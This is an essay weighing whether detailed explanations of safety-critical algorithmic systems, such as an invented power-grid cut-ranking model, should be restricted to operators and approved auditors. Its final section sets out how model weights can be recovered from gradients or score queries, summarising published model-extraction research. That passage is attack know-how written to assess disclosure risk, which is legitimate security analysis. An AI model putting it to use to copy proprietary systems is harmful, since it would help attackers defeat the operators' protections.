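# Limiting explanations of safety-critical algorithmic systems to approved auditors

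## Explanations, safety-critical systems and their possible audiences

Computer programs help to run power grids, fly aircraft and steer cars, and people can die when one fails. Engineers and regulators therefore want to know why these systems behave as they do, and researchers have developed many ways of explaining them. It is less settled who should read the explanations. One proposal would restrict detailed explanations to the operator, meaning the person or institution that runs the system and acts on its output, and to approved auditors, whom a public authority has licensed, designated or appointed to examine it. Everyone else would get a summary or nothing. Supporters worry mainly that attackers and competitors would otherwise read the detailed explanations. Critics reply that the people exposed to the danger would have to rely on someone else's account of it.

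### Safety-critical systems and safety cases

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off a service they depend on. Engineers often use a slightly different definition by the computer scientist John Knight, which covers failures that could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment (cited in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The first definition includes services because an electricity or water failure may hurt nobody directly but cause harm later, when a heater or a medical device stops working.

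*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases) draws lessons for AI from past disasters. It treats safety as a property of a whole socio-technical system, meaning the equipment together with the people, organisations and rules around it. On this view, calling a component safe means very little without a context of use. An engineer who claims that a system is safe is claiming that it will avoid losses in every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. An explanation of the model alone can therefore miss the cause of an accident.

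In many industries, the developer or operator writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases entered the British nuclear industry in 1965 and spread from there. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should start the safety case when design begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Otherwise, they write, it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached.

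Explanations can form part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists evidence that explains a model's behaviour alongside test results, comparisons with a baseline and expert judgement. In principle, a developer could argue from tests alone that a model nobody can explain is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues would find that argument weak, because they attribute the safety of aircraft to engineering decisions made throughout development and see testing as only one step in the safety argument.

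### An invented power cut

In this invented example, a regional grid operator uses a learned model, a program that derives its rules from past data, to rank forty districts for emergency power cuts. When demand is about to exceed supply, controllers have minutes to disconnect some customers before the network becomes unstable. The model scores each district on five inputs: how much power a cut would save, the condition of the local lines, the presence of hospitals and similar sites, the number of households registered as depending on electrical medical equipment, and the time since the last cut.

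One January evening the controllers cut power to the top three districts for three hours. A woman in the third-ranked district relied on a home ventilator with a two-hour battery, and an ambulance had to take her to hospital. She had moved house in the autumn, but the register still held her old address, so the model received a count of zero ventilator users for her new district. If the register had held her new address, the district would have ranked ninth and kept its power.

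A clerical process two departments away failed. The model worked as its builders intended, so an engineer who examined only the code and the weights would have found nothing wrong.

### What an explanation is

An explanation is an account, usable by its reader, of why a system produced a result or how it behaves in general. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions, all of which name an addressee or a target group. The strictest counts information as an explanation only if it makes any representative member of the group understand the matter, while the loosest requires only that it contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues prefer the looser wording because explaining usually takes several exchanges, and they add that every explanation has a context and a goal.

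By that definition, the grid operator's technical manual may explain the ranking to a control engineer but not to the woman with the ventilator. Leue and colleagues also distinguish stakeholders from addressees, since a person can have a stake in a system without wanting an explanation of it. A restriction adds another group, people who want an explanation but are not allowed to have one.

Explanations also differ in what they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, the woman's district ranked third that evening because a cut there would save a lot of power, its lines were sound and the register showed no ventilator users. A global explanation describes how the whole system behaves, which here means how the model weighs its five inputs across all districts and conditions. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York,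 Ward says that developers mostly need global explanations so that they can predict and correct bad behaviour, while end users and anyone investigating an accident need local ones.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change, for example that a correct address would have moved the district to ninth place. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined what American law demands of human decision-makers. They found that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know one of three things: the main factors in a decision, whether changing a certain factor would have changed it, or why two similar cases came out differently. All three concern how inputs affect an output, and a person can often answer them without describing the process that connects them. However, Sheh and Monteath (2026) warn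 in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that if someone asks a high-reliability system how far an attribute would have to move to change the decision, the answer will be complex where the boundary between outcomes is complex.

Sheh and Monteath add that an explanation can fit a decision and still be wrong about how the system reached it. Infinitely many explanations are consistent with any one output, but only one matches the actual process. They call an explanation introspective if it comes from that process, and a post-hoc rationalisation if someone constructs it from the system's inputs and outputs. They judge most explanations of machine-learning systems to be post-hoc to some degree. Such an explanation may hold for the cases its makers examined but fail in others, and nobody can find out which without probing the system. The recipient may be unable to tell whether an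 explanation is introspective or post-hoc.

### Code, explanation and justification

Disclosing a system's code is different from explaining the system. Sheh and Monteath grant that printing every weight in a neural network, and every activation (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output), would in a limiting sense give a true account of it. For all but the most trivial problems, that account would also be useless to a human reader. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, similarly distinguish openness from transparency in organisations. They use "openness" to mean an attitude of the discloser. Transparency is a state of affairs in which a particular audience has information that it can obtain and understand, and that is sufficient for a particular purpose, so an organisation can be very open without informing its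 audience.

A grid operator can tell a customer in two sentences why she lost power without releasing any code. The dangers of publishing code, weights or network maps are therefore not enough to justify keeping explanations secret. Such an explanation might carry its own risks, but that would have to be argued separately.

Justifying the use of a system is different again. Even if the operator explains the January ranking completely and correctly, somebody can still ask who decided to make medical dependence one input among five rather than an absolute bar to a cut, and why. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes "machine transparency", which is visibility of a system's inner workings, including explanations of its output, from "assurance transparency", which is visibility of the decisions people make around the system, from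 design to retirement. In discussions of AI ethics, "transparency" often refers only to machine transparency. Hayes and colleagues reserve the term "moral transparency" for information that lets an audience judge how something supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. An auditor who could inspect every weight in the grid model but could not read the minutes of the meeting where the inputs were chosen would be badly placed to make that judgement.

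### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how machine-learning systems work, a distinction that later writers, including Hayes and colleagues, have adopted. The first is deliberate secrecy. Owners hide a system to protect intellectual property or to prevent gaming, in which people change their behaviour to get the output they want without changing what the system is meant to measure. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity, since some learned models work at such a scale, and in terms so remote from human concepts, that even specialists cannot follow them.

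If the grid operator published everything it had, it would remove the obstacle of secrecy but not those of complexity and lack of skill. The woman with the ventilator could not read the files, and a control engineer who could read them might still be unable to say why the model produced a given score. Restricting the same files to approved auditors restores secrecy for everyone else and does nothing to reduce complexity, even for the auditors. It can help with skill, since the operator can select auditors who have it, but everyone else remains as unskilled as before. The restriction also excludes skilled outsiders, such as an academic engineer who might have spotted the problem with the register.

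Limiting explanations to approved auditors adds secrecy compared with full publication, but removes some compared with publishing nothing, which is what many operators do today. Hayes and colleagues cite a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys under which a process is opaque relative to a particular person at a particular time. This definition suits the proposal well. The grid model could be opaque to residents because a rule keeps them out, and to the auditor because it is hard to understand.

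### Six readers and one standard

At least six kinds of reader might want an explanation of a safety-critical system. The operator's staff need to know when to trust an output and when to override it. Regulators need to know enough to write rules and to permit or forbid a use. Auditors check the operator's claims against the evidence, though how much they may see varies by scheme. Accident investigators reconstruct accidents to prevent similar ones. Affected people, meaning those harmed by an output or failure or subject to a decision the system informs, may want to contest the result, claim compensation or take precautions. The public has to decide whether to accept such systems at all.

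Giving explanations only to the operator has a known weakness. O'Shaughnessy (2023) points out in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that when developers are the only users of explanations, the same organisation produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it. Giving approved auditors access would partly answer this objection by adding a judge from outside the organisation.

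The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, has tried to specify what information different audiences should get about autonomous systems. It approved a transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021, and IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists it as active. The standard covers safety-critical systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft in *IEEE P7001* while they were working on it, and Winfield chaired the working group. The draft defines transparency as giving a stakeholder information that is honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. It sets a separate scale, from 0 (nothing) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

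The scales for users and investigators differ in kind as well as degree. In the version for robots, users start with a manual at level 1 and an interactive simulation at level 2. Level 3 gives them a function that answers "why did you just do that?", which is a local explanation, and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if...?", which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Investigators start with a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Higher levels add a time-stamped log of inputs and actions, then the system's high-level decisions, then the reasons for those decisions, and finally tools for viewing the log. Recording the reasons matters in practice. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* recalls that early driverless cars carried simple data recorders, which let investigators learn what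 went wrong but not why.

For certifiers, the scale begins with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and higher levels may require source code and details of the training data. For the general public, it begins by requiring a machine to identify itself as a machine, then adds warnings and information about the data it collects. These measures suit a robot in a hospital corridor but would do little for the woman with the ventilator, who never interacts with the grid model.

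Winfield and colleagues use the example of an invented hospital cleaning robot. Its maker aims for level 2 for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers, and gives reasons for not going further. Supporters of restricted explanations can take some encouragement from this example, in which engineers accept that different readers should get different information. The drafters also acknowledge a tension between transparency and security, where lack of transparency "is often a first line of defence".

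The scheme only partly supports the proposal to restrict explanations, because its levels are minimums and the proposal needs upper limits. A maker who reaches level 3 for certifiers must give them at least that much, but nothing in the scheme as Winfield and colleagues describe it forbids showing the same material to the public. The minimum for the public can also be very low. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a maker could comply and offer bystanders nothing. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading for this reason, and want makers to report the level for each group. The five groups also have no separate category for people the system has injured, who count as members of the public and learn more only through a lawyer or an expert witness.

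### Four versions of one explanation

The grid operator could explain the January cut in at least four ways.

| Version | Contents | Possible readers |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation | Code, weights, training data, test results, the safety case, records of design decisions and a map of the network | The operator's engineers; an approved auditor |
| Incident report | A timed log of the evening, the scores of all forty districts, the influence of each input and the error in the register, without the code or the map | The regulator; accident investigators; expert witnesses |
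| Letter to the resident | Her district ranked third because a cut there would save a lot of power and the register showed no ventilator users; with her correct address it would have ranked ninth | The resident and her lawyer |
| Public sentence | In an emergency, software helps controllers to choose which districts lose power | Anyone |

The full documentation is a restricted explanation, meaning that only named classes of reader may see it. Under a strict form of the proposal, the incident report and even the letter would also be restricted.

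A shorter version is more useful to some readers. The letter contains the one fact that the woman can act on, and she would probably never find it in the full documentation. The public sentence is true but doesn't help other ventilator users who have recently moved house. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a design pattern for such situations, in which a system keeps one shared body of evidence and gives each audience its own view of it. They argue that whether someone understands a thing well enough depends on who the person is, what the thing is and what the understanding is for. What is true does not depend on the audience or purpose, and a simplification has to preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use.

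That last condition is hard to enforce when explanations are restricted. If the letter said only that the district ranked third because a cut there would save a lot of power, every word would be correct, but the woman would believe that nobody had made a mistake. Only a reader of the incident report or the full documentation could notice the omission. Sheh and Monteath accept that a plausible, readily accepted explanation may serve better than a true one in some everyday uses, such as when a service robot has surprised its owner. They exclude forensic and compliance work, where people need the real reason, and the IEEE draft rules out anything false or deceptive. A letter to someone who nearly died in a power cut surely belongs under the stricter rule, but she cannot check whether the operator followed it.

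### Decisions about persons and hazards to bystanders

Much of the writing on explanation is about explaining a system's decision about a person to that person. American credit law is the usual model. O'Shaughnessy describes how a lender who refuses an application must give specific reasons, including every principal factor, though the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The refusal is based on the applicant's own data, so the applicant can correct errors in it or try to improve it. The EU's right to explanation also concerns decisions about individuals.

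Safety-critical systems often make no decisions about particular people. Braking software that fails to detect a pedestrian has not assessed that person, who is a bystander to a hazard and has no file to correct or application to resubmit. The scope of the IEEE standard, as reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), covers harms of this general sort, including wrongs that "affect no-one in particular" but damage society or the environment. The woman with the ventilator is a borderline case. The model scored her district and nobody decided anything about her, but she should have been counted in its data.

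Does a bystander have the same claim to an explanation as a refused borrower? According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society generally expects a decision-maker to explain a decision when it affected someone else, there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The power cut meets all three conditions. But they determine only when someone owes an explanation, not who should receive it, so a report to a regulator might be enough.

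Doshi-Velez and colleagues also give an example that weakens the bystander's claim. Under strict liability in American product law, a person injured by a poor product design can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose it. Where such a rule applies, compensation is no longer a reason to demand an explanation of the decision. Prevention is still a reason, though investigators can pursue it on everyone's behalf. But only the woman herself can take precautions, such as buying a larger battery or checking her entry in the register, and for that she has to know something about how the operator chooses districts.

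A lender can give its reasons to one applicant and keep them from everyone else, but the grid operator cannot explain the hazard privately to everyone it affects. The hazard affects every household in forty districts, so telling them all would make the explanation public.

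## The argument for keeping detailed explanations from the public

The case for restriction has four premises, which different authors have defended separately:

1. Publishing detailed explanations creates a serious risk, because attackers, competitors and people who want to game the system will read them too.
2. The public gains little from the detail, because most people cannot use it.
3. Approved auditors can check the system on the public's behalf.
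4. Other means, such as a short personal explanation or compensation, can protect the people whom a system harms or judges.

If all four are true, it seems reasonable to give detailed explanations only to operators and approved auditors. The risk alone would not justify this. A map of flood defences could help a saboteur, but the people who live behind them have good reason to want it, and a government might well publish it anyway. Supporters must therefore also show that the public would lose little and that someone competent would still check the systems.

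The premises also have to hold for the same material. They look strong for the grid operator's network map but weak for the letter to the woman with the ventilator.

### Where the argument comes from

Supporters can draw on three authors or pairs of authors in particular, though none writes mainly about safety-critical systems or defends exactly this conclusion.

Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, proposed "qualified transparency" for search engines and internet providers. These companies kept their ranking and traffic rules secret, so a website's owner could not tell whether a search engine had ranked it unfairly low. Pasquale wanted specialists at two American regulators to understand the secret rules fully, without requiring the companies to publish them. He compared this to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles national security secrets in a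 controlled setting. He also suggested an expert council to follow up complaints and issue reports. Its experts might read company material in a reading room without taking it away.

A large part of the reason for secrecy was that if a search engine published its whole method, spammers would exploit it and the rankings would lose their value. Pasquale treated physical hazards differently. When critics accused some gas companies of endangering water supplies with secret extraction methods, he could imagine the state disclosing the methods and compensating the owners. A drilling method still works after it is disclosed, but a ranking method may not. Safety-critical systems can resemble either case. Automatic brakes still work when people know how they detect pedestrians, but a security filter might stop working if people knew how it detects threats.

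Pasquale also asked companies to reveal more. He found their reasons for absolute secrecy unconvincing. His model was the French data protection authority, under which people can see and correct the data organisations hold about them. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) extended the project to finance and personal reputation. In Joseph and Pasquale's *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014), he called for much more aggressive policing of how large firms use data and warned that industries were increasingly capturing their regulators.

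He later became more pessimistic. In Nesta's *Law Professor Frank Pasquale Q&A*, he said that he had assumed a decade or more of conscientious, expert government when he proposed the book's reforms, and that the first Trump administration had abandoned that kind of government. He thought the companies had in effect captured or neutered many of the institutions meant to enforce the law against them. If only regulators may see how a system works and the regulators are not doing their job, qualified transparency gives the public very little.

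de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, comes closest to stating the whole argument. He begins by presuming that everyone should see everything, from the training data to the final decisions, and then considers four objections:

- Published datasets would expose private information.
- Published models would invite gaming, and could stigmatise groups whose characteristics they use.
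- Companies would lose their advantage over competitors.
- Many models are so hard to interpret that publishing them would explain little.

He concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should have full transparency, while each affected person should get a full explanation of the decision about them. His examples are mostly loans, insurance, tax inspection, policing and airport security.

De Laat supports the restriction because of privacy, company secrets and the risk that people will game the systems, not because the public can't understand the explanations. He treats the difficulty of interpreting models as a reason to build more interpretable ones, even if they are somewhat less accurate. He would open systems to everyone if designers made them intelligible and hard to manipulate. He accepts company secrecy as a political concession, since he sees no quick way to make firms give up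 their property claims.

Some of this reasoning applies to the power cut. A register of people who depend on medical equipment is the kind of dataset de Laat would keep from the public. Gaming is less of a worry for most of the model's inputs, because residents cannot change the condition of the local lines, though somebody might falsely register as a ventilator user. His promise of a full explanation to each affected person is harder to apply, because he means a person the system made a decision about, whereas the grid model ranked a district.

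Knowles and Richards (2021) add an argument about trust in *The Sanction of Authority*. They point out that people do not choose most of the AI systems that affect them, and often do not know that they have encountered one. Nobody could assess every system. In other parts of life, people deal with this kind of dependence by trusting institutions. A patient usually trusts a doctor because doctors must be trained and licensed, without checking the doctor's knowledge of anatomy.

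Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that public trust grows when people can see that rules exist and that somebody has the power to enforce them. They conclude that the public needs "the sanction of authority", meaning the judgement of expert auditors who have examined a system's documentation. They suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it might imply that people have to judge the system for themselves.

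They think public explanations of inner workings are unnecessary and possibly counterproductive, but they do not argue that such explanations are dangerous or that systems should be secret. They want the public and its advocates to be able to scrutinise systems and bring lawsuits, and authorities to announce any harmful system they find and withdraw it. They also wrote that the regulatory structure their argument depends on had yet to be built.

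Knowles and Richards make a theoretical argument and report no experiment. A more basic problem is that people can trust an auditor who does not deserve it. Knowles and Richards answer that institutions become more trustworthy by trying to earn trust. That seems plausible in fields such as medicine, where failures often come to light, but it is less plausible where only the auditor and the operator could recognise a failure.

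### Whether lay readers can use the detail

The claim that the public gains little from detail is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can show people explanations and measure how they use them.

There is some reason to believe this argument. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that anyone who can see a system can understand and govern it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, draws on EU law and experience of developing explainable systems, and finds that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on. One common method assigns a weight to each input, so a 55-year-old loan applicant might learn that age contributed 40% towards the refusal. The applicant might be able to use that in a discrimination claim, but cannot change their age. Advice to cancel some credit cards would be more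 practical.

Górski wants lenders to supplement the technical account of a decision with a legal justification. He does not conclude that consumers should receive less. So a person can accept that technical explanations often fail lay readers and still think those readers deserve a better explanation.

Controlled experiments have produced mixed results. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested how well 199 people online could learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some participants saw the algorithm's inner workings and others did not. Some could change an applicant's details and watch the result change, while others had a static page.

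Showing participants the algorithm's inner workings improved their comprehension. Letting them experiment with the inputs improved it more but took longer. Neither the type of explanation nor the participants' level of understanding affected how much they trusted the algorithm. This partly supports Knowles and Richards, who doubt that explanations produce trust, but there was no sign that explanations reduced it. The improved comprehension also counts against the idea that lay people cannot follow an explanation of how a system works.

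*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports a serious drawback to showing people how a model works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of an apartment or eight, and whether participants could see how it combined them. The models' predictions were the same in each case.

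People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its output. The researchers thought information overload was the likely reason.

Both studies used short tasks that put no one in danger, so they are only indirect evidence about power grids or aircraft. A woman whose ventilator depends on a system would probably read an explanation of it more carefully than a paid participant would. The admissions algorithm and the apartment model were also much simpler than many real systems. Still, the results suggest that the claim "the public cannot use detail" is too broad. Lay readers can learn how a simple model behaves, especially by trying it out, though extra detail may distract them from errors. It could also distract an auditor with several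 thousand pages to read, but training presumably helps.

The results also support a kind of disclosure that supporters of restriction seldom discuss. LSE Media Policy Project's *Transparency has to be open to all and designed with a purpose* (2016) proposed letting citizens enter different inputs into an algorithm and see the outputs. This would show them how the system treats other people, which they normally cannot see. The grid operator could offer residents a simulator in which they add a ventilator user to an imaginary district and watch its rank change. This would be a practical global explanation, and the operator would not have to publish the code or the network map. An attacker who queried the simulator many times might still learn something from it.

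### Readers who hold no approval

Findings from experiments with ordinary participants apply only to ordinary readers. Knowles and Richards define the public as average, relatively non-technical citizens, which is reasonable for their purposes. But a published document also reaches engineers, academics and journalists who have no official approval. They may find a fault and explain it to everyone else.

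*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, matches a remedy to each of the three sources of opacity. The remedy for lack of skill is an expert interpreter, and the remedy for deliberate secrecy is to ask whether the reasons for it are good enough. The public's lack of skill is therefore a reason to provide interpreters, but not by itself a reason to withhold the material from interpreters the state has not chosen.

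In an example from Pasquale's own article, the federal communications regulator, which he wanted to entrust with secret information, had to learn about a problem from outsiders. A dissatisfied customer of Comcast, then the largest American broadband provider, tested the service for six weeks and concluded that the company was interfering with file-sharing by sending fake data packets that appeared to come from the user. It took an engineer and investigative reporters months to get the regulator to investigate. The regulator ruled against Comcast, but a court later held that it had lacked the authority to regulate the practice.

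Supporters of restriction could point out that these outsiders managed without any confidential explanation, by watching what the network did. The New Zealand document *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* lists journalism, qualitative research, legal action and black-box testing as ways of examining automated decisions from outside. However, a power grid or an aircraft is much harder to test in this way than a home internet connection. For example, nobody can cause a supply emergency to see which districts lose power.

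Outsiders have also used documents when they could get them. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that public interest litigants obtained a computer model behind the Environmental Protection Agency's greenhouse gas policy through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from American federal agencies. The law was less helpful after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew members. NASA received dozens of requests for information, but the company with major responsibility for the shuttle was a private contractor, so requesters could not get its records under the Act.

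Several writers who favour strong official oversight also want outsiders involved. Georgetown Law (2024) recommends that agencies have full access to the systems they regulate and involve affected communities, journalists and academics. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audit arrangements in finance, environmental regulation and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable. A public authority could approve some of these outsiders as auditors, such as university engineers. That would add expertise, but the authority would still decide which of its critics may read the evidence.

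Defenders of restriction have a stronger answer. Attackers also vary in skill, and a single capable one can make publication dangerous if a single capable engineer is enough to make it worthwhile. Public records also attract readers their advocates did not have in mind. According to the Knight Institute essay, businesses make the overwhelming majority of requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

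This answer depends on how much harm the attacker could do, so it supports the claim that publication is risky but not the claim that the public has little to gain. The average person's understanding is a poor measure of the value of publication, because most people benefit from what a few others find. Supporters of restriction would do better to concede that secrecy deprives the public of this benefit and argue that the danger of publication outweighs the loss.

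### The democratic objection

Citizens might have a claim to know how a system works even if nobody outside the operator and its auditors could find a fault in it. Regulators act in the public's name, and some citizens will bear the consequences.

The Knight Institute essay distinguishes requiring companies to inform regulators, which is meant to enable expert supervision, from requiring governments to inform anyone who asks, which is meant to let people take part in governing themselves. It calls both essential and says neither can replace the other. It also criticises definitions of accountability under which an organisation only has to show that its system followed the rules. An auditor could truthfully certify that the grid model gives medical dependence exactly the weight the operator specified, even if residents might want to dispute that weight.

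Defenders can reply that open-government law already contains exceptions. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, exempts trade secrets, properly classified information and certain law enforcement records. But these are exceptions to a presumption of openness, and Congress meant officials and courts to read them narrowly. Restricting explanations would reverse that presumption, so a resident would have to show why she should see them.

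In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) recognises that democracy needs publicity but that some policies would fail if officials carried them out in the open. He argues that a government secret is legitimate only if the decision to keep it is public. Citizens do not have to know the content, but they must be able to debate whether such content should be secret.

Under this test, a grid operator could not decide what to withhold on its own or in a private agreement with a regulator. A legislature could, after an open debate about which explanations to restrict and who may read them. Defenders' best reply to Thompson is therefore to accept his condition. A public statute on restricted explanations would be more democratic than the present situation, in which companies often make the choice themselves. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017), a dissertation that Thompson supervised, also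 supports them. Bruno argues that secrecy and transparency complement each other, and that officials in a democracy can have both duties to disclose and limited permissions to act in secret.

The condition may be hard to satisfy in practice. Citizens cannot judge whether secrecy is necessary without some evidence of the danger, which the government may also want to keep secret. Someone also has to decide whether each document falls under the public rule. After a public debate, a legislature might approve secrecy for "security-sensitive technical information" with network maps in mind, and an operator might then apply the phrase to an embarrassing incident report, a use the debate had not covered.

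Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, looks at how much outsiders know about a secret's existence. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. It is shallow when the public knows that the government is withholding particular information. Most secrets lie between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

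Deep secrets are worse for democratic control because nobody can object to them. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes, for example, that it is hard to request a record without knowing it exists. Pozen accepts that national security may sometimes require deep secrets, but thinks they conflict with democratic values. He suggests disclosing them in general terms.

The grid operator could easily apply that remedy. Residents learn almost nothing about the model from the one-sentence public version of its explanation, but they do learn that the model exists. A public list of restricted explanations, with the name of the auditor who has read each one, would go further. Defenders can fairly claim that their proposal makes secrets shallower than they are now. It also adds readers from outside the organisation, which matters because, on Pozen's account, a secret is deeper when the people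 who know it are all alike.

A shallow secret can contain a deeper one, though. Suppose residents know about the model and know that an auditor has read a report on the January power cut, but don't know that the report describes an error in the register. The woman with the ventilator has no particular reason to ask about her old address, so general disclosure would not have helped her much. To avoid this, the operator would have to publish what kinds of fault an audit found, as well as the fact that it took place.

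Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, raises the related problem that shallow secrets can conceal illegal government conduct, even though everyone knows the government is withholding something. Defenders would say that an approved auditor could discover the illegality and report it. That is a reasonable reply to the democratic objection only if the auditor is independent and has a duty to speak.

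In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the political community can determine that those who hold it are using it properly and have the authority to use it. People in power who use a computer system to make decisions must therefore be able to explain their use of it to the community. This duty does not depend on whether the system has wronged a particular person. It is also separate from an individual's moral right to an explanation, so honouring that right would not fulfil the duty to the community.

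This directly challenges the idea that auditors and personal explanations are together enough. Even if an auditor were satisfied and the woman with the ventilator had her letter, the other residents of forty districts still could not tell whether the operator was using its power fairly. The challenge applies most clearly to systems that distribute burdens among people, as the grid model does. Braking software exercises power in a weaker sense, if at all, although the officials who allow it on public roads certainly exercise power.

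Auditors might act as the community's representatives, just as citizens rely on others to inspect nuclear plants. Citizens can usually judge their representatives by results and arguments that they can see. But if the state appoints the auditors and the evidence is secret, the community has to trust the same authorities whose conduct it is trying to assess.

Defenders do better to dispute how much detail Lazar's argument requires. Residents could assess the grid operator's policy if they knew the model's five inputs, roughly how it weighs them, who approved it and why medical dependence does not rule out a cut. They would not need the source code, the health register or a map of the network. Knowles and Richards similarly observe that people cannot learn from a model's inner workings why anyone considered it good enough to use. If so, the operator could meet most of its duty to the community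 by publishing the rules and the reasons for them, while still restricting the technical files.

That would be a much narrower restriction than the strict form of the proposal, which keeps even the incident report and the letter secret. Residents would still have to trust that the model follows the published rule, because publication alone would not prove it. In January the rule was supposed to account for households that depend on medical equipment, but the model received a count of zero.

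## What a published explanation can reveal to attackers and competitors

The case for restriction starts with the harm that attackers, competitors and people who game a system could do with a detailed explanation. De Laat added the risk of exposing private data. The seriousness of these dangers depends on how much a reader can work out from an explanation, and researchers have found in experiments that this varies greatly with the kind of explanation.

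### Recovering a simple model

Suppose the grid operator's model had only three inputs and added them up. Let *p* be the power that a cut would save, in megawatts, *l* the condition of the local lines on a scale from 0 to 10, and *h* the number of registered households that depend on medical equipment. The score might be:

score = 10 + 3*p* + 2*l* − 5*h*

The district with the highest score loses power first. The weights are 3, 2 and −5, the constant is 10, and the operator keeps all four secret.

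A common kind of explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. Here an extra megawatt always adds 3 points, so the gradient is (3, 2, −5) for every district. Anyone who receives one gradient has all three weights. The gradient leaves out the constant, but the constant is the same for every district, so it cannot affect the ranking. A reader who also knows one district's inputs and score can find the constant by subtraction.

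Someone who sees only scores has four unknown numbers to find, and so needs four queries:

| Invented district (*p*, *l*, *h*) | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 10 | The constant is 10 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 13 | The weight on power is 13 − 10 = 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 12 | The weight on lines is 12 − 10 = 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | The weight on households is 5 − 10 = −5 |

An attacker can therefore recover this model from its scores too, and the explanation saves only three queries. The saving grows with the number of inputs, because recovering a linear model with a hundred inputs and a constant takes 101 scores but still only one gradient.

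An attacker may be able to work out the model's weights without submitting any queries. The incident report on the January cut lists the scores of all forty districts. If it also listed their inputs, a reader could write an equation for each district and solve any four independent ones for the weights. The report also gives the influence of each input, which in a linear model might mean the weight multiplied by the input's value. If so, a reader who knows the value can divide the influence by it to get the weight, unless the value is zero, as the household count was for the woman's district.

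Her letter reveals much less. It says that one more registered household would have moved the district from third place to ninth. She can infer that a household is worth more points than the gap between her district and the one then in ninth place, but she does not know the size of that gap.

### Experiments on copying models

In model extraction, an attacker copies a complex model by sending it queries, collecting the answers and training a new model to give the same ones. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied how much gradients help the attacker.

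An attacker who can see the gradients of a small neural network can provably recover its weights if the network has one hidden layer whose units switch on or off depending on the input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The attacker moves along a straight line through the possible inputs, looking for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the two gradients gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for a plus or minus sign. The attacker repeats this for every unit, then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs. With *h* hidden units, the method needs on the order of *h* log *h* queries, however many inputs the network has. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'.

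Milli and colleagues then tried a cruder method on image classifiers. They trained a copy to match the original's predictions and, in some runs, its gradients. The simplest classifier of handwritten digits had 784 inputs and no constant term. Copying it took one query with a gradient, but would have taken 784 with predictions alone. Copying a larger digit classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For the two largest networks, which classified small photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold. When the researchers used one of these two designs to copy the other, gradients helped very little in one direction but still cut queries tenfold in the other.

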